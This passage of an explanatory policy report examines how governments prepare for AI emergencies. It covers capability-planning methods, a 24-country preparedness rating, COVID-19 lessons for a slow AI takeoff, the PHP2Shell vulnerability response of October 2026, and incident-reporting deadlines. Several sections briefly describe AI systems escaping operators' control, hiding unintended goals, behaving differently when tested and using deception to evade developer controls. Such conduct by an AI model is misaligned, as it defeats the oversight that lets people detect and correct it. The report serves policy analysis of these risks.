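| AI-aided outbreak of disease (S = 2) | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: passes | A = 0: fails |
| Loss of control of an AI system (S = 3) | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: passes | A = 1, E = 3, X = 2: passes |
| **No-regret count** | **3** | **1** |

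Coordination ranks higher because it helps a little in every scenario. Counting only the scenarios where a capability is decisive (E = 3 and X ≤ 2) reverses the order, because coordination is decisive in none and cutting off computing power is decisive in one. A government that used only the no-regret rule might therefore neglect the one measure that could stop the worst of the three crises.

The counts are also sensitive to individual ratings and to the mix of scenarios. If a rater decided that cutting off computing power would do severe harm in the third scenario (X = 3), that measure's no-regret count would fall to zero. Adding five more loss-of-control scenarios with the same ratings would raise the share in which it passes from 33% (1 of 3) to 75% (6 of 8), even though nothing in the world had changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out weights isn't neutral, because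 the choice of scenarios then acts as a weighting.

### What the pilot found

The research team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs, each needing up to five judgements. The team also tried using language models as raters, but wants to check them against experts before relying on them.

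Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding which risks it cares about most. But under four of their five rules, a capability passes if it is at least partially effective (E ≥ 2), so some of the agreement comes from this shared threshold. Under the rule that requires decisive effectiveness, mobilising institutions passed in only 0.04 of scenarios, or about one in 28. Containing an AI system's deployment had the highest share under that rule, at 0.32.

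The pilot also compared what each class of scenario required with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because health agencies and cybersecurity teams already exist and would do much the same work whether or not AI was involved. No comparable service exists to deal with an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

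Loss-of-control scenarios also needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the 12 would have only a 28% chance of succeeding at all of them (0.9¹²), assuming that failures are independent. However, one or two people's opinion that a capability has no substitute is weak evidence, particularly for an emergency nobody has faced. Responders in real crises often find alternatives that planners had not considered.

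Mengesha and colleagues call their list a map of demand and leave the audit of what each government has for later. Their results therefore can't show how ready any particular country is, or whether France, for example, is better prepared than Brazil.

### Rating 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, rates 24 countries, including China. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The 11 writers came from the conference, Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of the wider programme's three co-leads, and its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The writers were partly assessing their own government,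 but they published their rules in enough detail for others to apply them.

The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from laws, official notices and other public sources up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on every indicator, but published no overall scores. A country reaches a tier only by meeting a specific combination of conditions, not by accumulating points, so minor achievements can't make up for a missing essential. The rules for incident response are as follows.

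| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An emergency plan covering AI, a response to a real AI incident, a review or improvements afterwards, and either coordination between agencies or a record of recovery |
| A | A plan; an exercise or a real response; and coordination, a review or a record of recovery |
| B | A plan, and either coordination, an exercise or a real response |
| C | A plan, an exercise or a real response |
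| D | None of these |

Exercises and real responses count only if they took place in 2024 or later. The World Internet Conference describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The table below shows how many countries were in either tier for some of the indicators that most closely match the steps of a response.

| Indicator | Share of countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
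| Responding to incidents and reviewing them | About 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how AI systems are deployed | About a fifth |

Countries were more likely to have someone watching for AI risks than to have a reliable way for a company or hospital to report that something had gone wrong. To reach tier A for reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of receiving or handling a specific incident. Only about six of the 24 countries reached it.

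The share for reporting may be low partly because the laws are new. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents began on 2 August 2026, four weeks before the cut-off. That left the three rated EU members, France, Germany and Italy, little time to publish a case handled under that rule.

A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so secrecy can lower a country's rating, as it can on the GHS Index. The ratings also leave out military uses of AI.

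### Documents counted as capacity

Health preparedness scores have often given governments credit for plans that nobody had used. The World Internet Conference tries to avoid this by distinguishing between adopting a rule and carrying it out. For example, a law and a telephone number are not enough for tier A on its reporting indicator.

The incident-response indicator is weaker. A country can reach tier A with a plan, coordination rules and a single exercise, even if the exercise failed. To reach tier S, it must have responded to a real incident, so a country that has prevented every incident cannot get the highest rating. The conditions also don't measure speed, so a government that took three months to respond to an AI-aided attack would satisfy them as fully as one that took three hours.

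These rules can be tested on an earlier emergency, the COVID-19 pandemic. Before it, the UK had a plan for pandemic influenza and a cabinet committee that coordinated departments. It had also responded to swine flu in 2009 and held an official review of that response. Apart from the time limit, this record would have put the UK in tier S for pandemics. But the UK had also held Exercise Cygnus, which showed that the country couldn't cope with a severe pandemic. A rule that recorded only whether the exercise took place would have missed its most important result.

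Gandhi and colleagues mix documents with evidence of practice. They list Australia's 2018 health plan for chemical and biological incidents in the same column as a survey in which two of six Queensland hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological attack within a year. The survey is small, but it is better evidence than the plan of what would happen when contaminated patients arrived. The planning method avoids this problem because it doesn't rate any government.

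### Wealth counted as readiness

In the pandemic, it was hard to separate the effect of preparedness from the effects of money and good government. The Australian trial openly includes income as a measure of vulnerability, and most of its figures on chemical and biological risks come from the GHS Index, on which rich countries score higher. A score built from the framework to compare countries would therefore favour rich ones from the start.

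The World Internet Conference doesn't use income as an indicator, but it still rated the 13 high-income countries it assessed as better prepared overall than the other 11. This is partly because a country gets credit when its institutions publish research on AI safety, release test datasets or describe the access controls on their models, which is easier in countries with AI companies and well-funded universities. A small country that uses only foreign models could have an excellent emergency service and still be placed in low tiers on these indicators.

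The poorest group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Each country is rated on three indicators for monitoring and response, so changing one of the group's nine ratings moves its result by 11 percentage points. Its similarity to the upper-middle-income group could easily be a coincidence.

Wealth might still help in an AI emergency, since rich governments can pay for experts and backup systems. But it also increases exposure. Gandhi and colleagues count Australia's 97.1% internet penetration rate as a vulnerability because so many services depend on the network. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australia's banks, airlines and police and cost more than A$1 billion. A poorer country with more paper records might have kept some of those services running.

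### No outcome to test against

No one has shown that any of the three instruments has predictive validity, because too few AI emergencies have occurred to compare with the ratings. Researchers might eventually compare the World Internet Conference's tiers with how quickly countries contain AI incidents. But, as with outbreaks, countries that look harder for incidents may seem slower to contain them.

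Emergencies that didn't involve AI could provide a partial test sooner. The CrowdStrike failure hit many countries on the same day. Researchers could check whether countries with higher tiers restored their hospitals and airports faster, after allowing for how many computers ran the software. This would test the general ability to handle a technological failure, which a country would also need if AI caused one, but not the ability to contain an AI system that was acting against its operators' wishes.

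### Why planners don't wait for a disaster

Gandhi and colleagues defend assessing resilience before any shock occurs. They argue that policymakers often have to act on AI with little evidence, and that a structured forecast is essential even when there are few or no past responses to study. They offer the framework as a preliminary input to planning, to be improved as evidence arrives.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that good planning does not depend on prediction. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was caused by a different virus. A planner who had considered ten very different outbreaks would have been less surprised, even without knowing which was most likely.

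This is a convincing argument for making lists and looking for gaps, since the alternative is to start after people have been harmed, but it is a weaker argument for trusting the ratings. A careful analysis of 28 scenarios can still miss another one, and a capability that seems essential during planning may turn out to be useless. It is safest to buy capabilities that would be worth having even if most of the ratings were wrong.

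Some of the planning paper's own proposals meet that standard. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and check which contacts they already have with AI companies and foreign regulators. Neither step costs much. The paper cites research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues also want governments to revisit their scenarios at agreed points, because an American list based on scenarios from the mid-2000s remained in use long after the threats had changed.

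### Powers and plans

Direct reviews of governments have found gaps that officials could start to close without an index. In September 2025, TIME reported that a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had found that British ministers lack the emergency powers they would need in an AI disaster. The study's 34 proposals include powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. They also include a duty on AI companies to report serious security incidents, and regular exercises for officials. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the study, warned that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".

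The think tank wants Parliament to grant these powers, so it has a reason to stress what existing law can't do. Lawyers could test the claim by identifying which power, if any, would let a minister order a company to switch off a model the same evening in a given scenario. They could do this for the next review of the main emergency law, which is due in 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*.

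British risk planning also has gaps. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The government's risk register also treats AI as a chronic problem that worsens other risks, not as a possible sudden emergency. The 2026 assessment of national capabilities could fill that gap, but no department is responsible for working out what the whole government would need for an AI crisis.

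The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the US AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but found that it left open who would carry it out and with what authority. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Reporting requirements improve notification, but they do not improve the response if the office that receives the reports lacks the staff or legal power to act on them.

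China has moved towards formal emergency planning. Its authorities list AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September 2025, a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. A guide like this would presumably count as a plan under the World Internet Conference's rules, whether or not companies could follow it under pressure.

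*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no shared framework for recognising a loss of control incident and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment could fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. Without a threshold, there is no agreed time from which to measure a government's delay, so an inquiry would struggle to establish how late it acted.

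### Exercises for AI crises

Researchers have also been rehearsing AI crises with policymakers. Girven, a researcher at RAND, reported in October 2025 that a team there had run 52 crisis simulations in a year, using nine scenarios about very advanced AI. Each session lasted two hours, and together they totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. Two hours is long enough to reveal disagreements about who is in charge, but too short to test how people cope with fatigue, overloaded telephone lines or contradictory plans.

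The scenarios covered very different emergencies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four sessions in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, describe ten sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of a virus created with AI, while governments and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Running one scenario ten times has a clear advantage over a single national exercise, because if eight groups get stuck at the same point, the fault is more likely to lie in the institutions than in the participants.

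European governments have begun to take part too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Under the World Internet Conference's rules, an emergency exercise can raise a country that already has a plan and coordination arrangements from tier B to tier A, whatever the officials decide during it.

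## What past responses say about managing AI risk

Two-hour exercises can't show how institutions would handle a danger from AI that builds up over years. AI safety researchers have looked for evidence in COVID-19, a real emergency that governments had time to see coming. A software emergency in October 2026 is a smaller but more recent case, in which AI helped people find the danger and may have helped attackers exploit it.

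### The argument from COVID-19

In 2020, some AI safety researchers argued that the pandemic was a preview of slow takeoff, in which AI becomes extremely powerful over years instead of suddenly. On a common definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A four-year doubling means annual growth of about 19%, so even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than governments are used to.

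A slow AI takeoff may not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improve. Its apparent advantage is that people would have time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious. According to the argument, COVID-19 offered all of these opportunities and most institutions wasted them.

Most Western governments ignored warnings about the pandemic. They had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. But Taiwan acted early on the same warnings, so the pandemic doesn't show that every government would ignore such warnings.

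A critic of the argument pointed out that most governments did act within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. If infections double every four days, a 60-day delay multiplies them about 33,000 times. An economy that doubles every four years grows by only 3% in 60 days. A government that takes two months to decide could therefore fail in a pandemic and still be quick enough for AI policy. But this comparison is too favorable to governments, because AI's abilities could grow much faster than the economy, and governments might take years to decide without a crisis to force them.

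Consensus was also slow to form. As late as March 2020, some people still called COVID-19 overblown or no worse than flu. Calls to act early seemed like panic, while dismissing the danger seemed prudent. One reply was that powerful AI would be harder to overlook, because it would do much of the economy's work before it became dangerous. But people can agree that a technology is powerful and still disagree about the danger. Someone whose household robot has never caused trouble may take that as proof that the warnings were wrong. And even after people accepted that COVID-19 was an emergency, they took a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus spread through the air.

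The evidence that institutions learn from past emergencies is mixed. British exercises kept finding faults that had already come up after the first SARS case in 2003. But Uganda used nearly two decades of experience with related viruses to contain Ebola in 2026. Many governments also reacted faster to the Omicron variant than they had to the original coronavirus, though some banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home. Institutions seem to learn best from emergencies they handled themselves, and to apply the lessons best when the next emergency is similar. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because companies may learn little from each other's failures, and a stronger system may fail in new ways.

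### How an AI emergency would differ

In early 2020, health officials knew what to look for. They could count COVID-19 infections and deaths and compare the virus with earlier ones. There is no comparable way to count the AI systems that are pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and a capable system might hide that it is doing so. Officials could therefore have less evidence about AI risks than they had about COVID-19.

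Other differences make AI easier to manage. Slowing a virus requires billions of people to change their behaviour, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a government could order them to delay a release. Developers can also try to prevent a dangerous system from ever coming into use, whereas governments can make new diseases less likely but can't rule them out.

Having few developers helps less if they compete with one another. New Zealand's caution during the pandemic protected New Zealanders, but one company's caution doesn't protect anyone from another company's model. Governments also have much less control over models that anyone can download.

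Critics of the analogy also argued that COVID-19 created problems nobody had faced before. For example, countries short of masks could no longer buy them from places without an epidemic. By contrast, they expected the causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems grew stronger. Others answered that many of the worst failures in the pandemic were simple and foreseeable. American regulators delayed testing, and hospitals didn't start reusing scarce protective equipment when they could see that they would run out. The critic who had raised the objection conceded that these failures undermined it.

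On a more hopeful reading, countries eventually limited the damage, keeping deaths to a fraction of what an unchecked pandemic could have caused. Institutions might therefore prevent the worst of an AI emergency too, but only if people can recover from early mistakes. Governments that did badly in the first wave could do better in the second, but they might not get another chance after an AI system had permanently escaped human control.

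AI could also make the response itself faster, which nobody could test in 2020. The PHP emergency provides some evidence.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of the work on PHP, traces one of the flaws back to 2024 in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

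That year, a developer fixing a different bug noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when it ran out of space. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit this but couldn't show how. They worked on several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources.

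Audits that used AI models ended the argument. The security firm Calif began one on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault. The security company Wiz followed on 24 August. The Foundation then made the fix its top priority. In this case, AI mattered more for proving that the problem was serious than for noticing it.

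Three independent reports of the flaw within two weeks also suggest that attackers with similar tools could have found it before the fix was ready. In an earlier case, in July 2026, researchers at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a comparable flaw in WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. Attackers were using the flaw less than two days after the fix came out.

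AI has also given PHP's security team more reports to review. Between 1 July and 21 October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to help sort reports, but a person makes every decision.

The developers kept the flaws secret until two days before the planned release. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks that day, including an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of the attack tool and a short video. The rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed in order to respond. People spreading them kept recommending one setting as the remedy and left out the stopgap that would have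 helped.

The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the security company Chainguard still didn't wait for it and published software containing the fix early on 21 October. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified publishing early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny.

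Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it. If they had already kept an inventory of their software, they would have saved some of that time.

### Which intervals can be measured

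The start of the attacks is the hardest date to establish. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) puts the first attempts on 17 October, three days before the leak. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) records a suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. But OffSeq's decoy servers only imitate PHP and nobody can break into them, so they show what people tried but not whether it would have worked.

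| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signs to a proven attack | 2024, no exact date | 11 August 2026 | At least 19 months |
| Start of Calif's audit to its report | 30 July | 11 August | 12 days |
| Report to fix | 11 August | 21 October | 71 days |
| First recorded attempt to fix | 17 October | 21 October | 4 days |
| Leak to fix | 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | About 23 hours |
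| Fix to protected websites | 21 October | No agreed end | Unknown |
| Websites going offline to their return | 21 October | No combined record | Unknown |

The 23 hours make the response look faster than it was, because the developers had been preparing the fix for weeks. The date of the fix is also debatable. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 19 that the PHP team had patched seven more critical flaws that month, including one left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Counting to that date, the repair took about 100 days instead of 71.

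Nobody can fill in the last two rows, which matter most to the public. A fix protects a website only once its operator installs it, and Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix.

### Capacity or luck

According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, nobody had reported mass attacks by 26 October, five days after the PHP2Shell fix. A Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher had seen attackers take control of a decoy server 35 times, though he had set it up to make the attack easy.

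The response probably prevented some attacks. Distributors had the fix in advance, security agencies told operators to install it immediately, and many sites went offline until they could. But the response is unlikely to be the only reason attackers didn't take over more servers, because a large share stayed unpatched and attackers didn't take over large numbers of those either.

The number of servers that attackers take over depends on several things:

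Servers taken over = servers running PHP × share still vulnerable × share attacked × share of attacks that work

Greig reports a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Suppose half were vulnerable and attackers tried all of them. An attack that worked half the time would capture about 1.3 million servers, while one that worked once in 10,000 tries would capture 255. Faster patching could have halved either number, but the unreliability of the early attack tools could have reduced the number of captured servers by a factor of several thousand.

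That unreliability was partly luck. By 26 October, the security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had an attack that worked on standard servers, which it didn't release. If criminals had built the same tool in the first two days, the same response might have ended in disaster. Researchers could better separate capacity from luck by comparing break-ins at sites that patched on the first day with those at similar sites that waited a week.

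The absence of reports on 26 October was also weak evidence that there were no attacks, since companies often take weeks to discover a break-in. By 29 October one security company had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company said that a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that there were 25 servers and that the attackers had help from AI. The security company Palo Alto Networks also mistakenly linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim.

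Critics soon asked whether the alarm had been excessive. On 27 October, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that the security community was under scrutiny because the threats it had warned about were slow to appear. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The researchers who drew lessons from COVID-19 expected this for AI. They thought people who raise the alarm early would look foolish if the worst didn't happen. The warnings were reasonable given what anyone knew on 21 October, even if some of the predictions were wrong.

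PHP2Shell supports part of the COVID-19 argument. A small, expert team was warned in 2024 but couldn't agree on what to do until someone proved the danger. Then they worked around the clock and had a fix ready before any known mass attack. This is encouraging for AI risks that someone can safely demonstrate in advance, but less so for a danger like loss of control, because a convincing demonstration of it might already be an emergency.

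### Legal clocks for AI incidents

PHP's developers had no legal deadline for telling a government about the flaw. The largest AI developers now have one for certain incidents under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and fires.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
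|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
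| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a serious security breach, such as theft of a model | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, not necessarily the emergency services office. The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

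These deadlines suit investigations better than emergencies. Fifteen days after the PHP fix was 5 November. By then, attackers had broken into the 25 servers and researchers had published their findings. A report that day would have helped officials understand the attacks but not stop them. The shorter deadlines help only if the company recognises at once that the incident is serious enough for them to apply.

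SB 53's reporting rules also cover a narrow range of events. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception counts even if no one is injured, but only if a model uses it to evade its developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The AI-assisted attack on 25 servers would almost certainly not qualify, even if a model had done most of the work. Officials who rely on these reports could therefore miss smaller incidents they might learn from.

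The public can't yet judge how well the reporting works. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the reports or checking whether they arrived on time. A summary could give the median number of days from incident to discovery, and from discovery to report, without revealing company secrets.

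### A response-time target for AI incidents

A target for AI incidents could set time limits for detection, notification and response, as the 7-1-7 target does for outbreaks. Above all, it would need an agreed starting point. The PHP team took at least 21 months, 71 days or 23 hours to produce its fix, depending on whether the count starts from the first signs, the proven attack or the leak.

Legal reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, which is fair to the company but leaves out the time taken to detect it. Suppose two developers each have a model that begins copying data without permission on 1 March. One checks its logs daily, notices on 3 March and reports on 10 March. The other checks quarterly, notices on 31 May and reports on 2 June. Measured from discovery, the less careful developer was faster, taking two days rather than seven, even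 though its report came 84 days later.

A better rule would record the same four dates as for outbreaks, adapted to AI:

- **Emergence** is the earliest harmful act by the system, or by someone misusing it, that investigators can later find in the logs.
- **Detection** is when a person or an automated monitor first recorded a suspicion, even if nobody had confirmed it.
- **Notification** is when an authority with the power to act first received a report.
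- **Completion** is when responders finished a fixed list of actions, such as cutting off access, preserving evidence and warning the people affected.

Under these definitions, the PHP team detected its flaw in 2024, although the developers had only a theory at the time. Dating detection from the proof would hide the longest delay in the case, which came between the suspicion and the proof.

The emergence date depends on companies keeping their logs, so the target would need a minimum retention period for them. It would also need a different starting point for models that people download and run themselves, since the developer has no logs of that use. The first harm that a victim can document is probably the best substitute, though it will usually come later.

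The time limits should depend on how fast the harm can spread. A day may be too long if an AI system is attacking hospitals, while a week may be reasonable for a fault that gives a few users bad advice. Regulators don't yet have enough documented AI incidents to base the limits on, so they could collect the dates first and set firm limits later.

As with outbreaks, a target that rewarded only speed would encourage false alarms. PHP's security team handled more than six unusable reports for every flaw it published. Alongside response times, regulators could publish the share of reports that turned out to matter. They should also check that the response worked, for instance by counting how many affected systems are safe a week later. The PHP team released its fix on 21 October, and many servers still don't have it.
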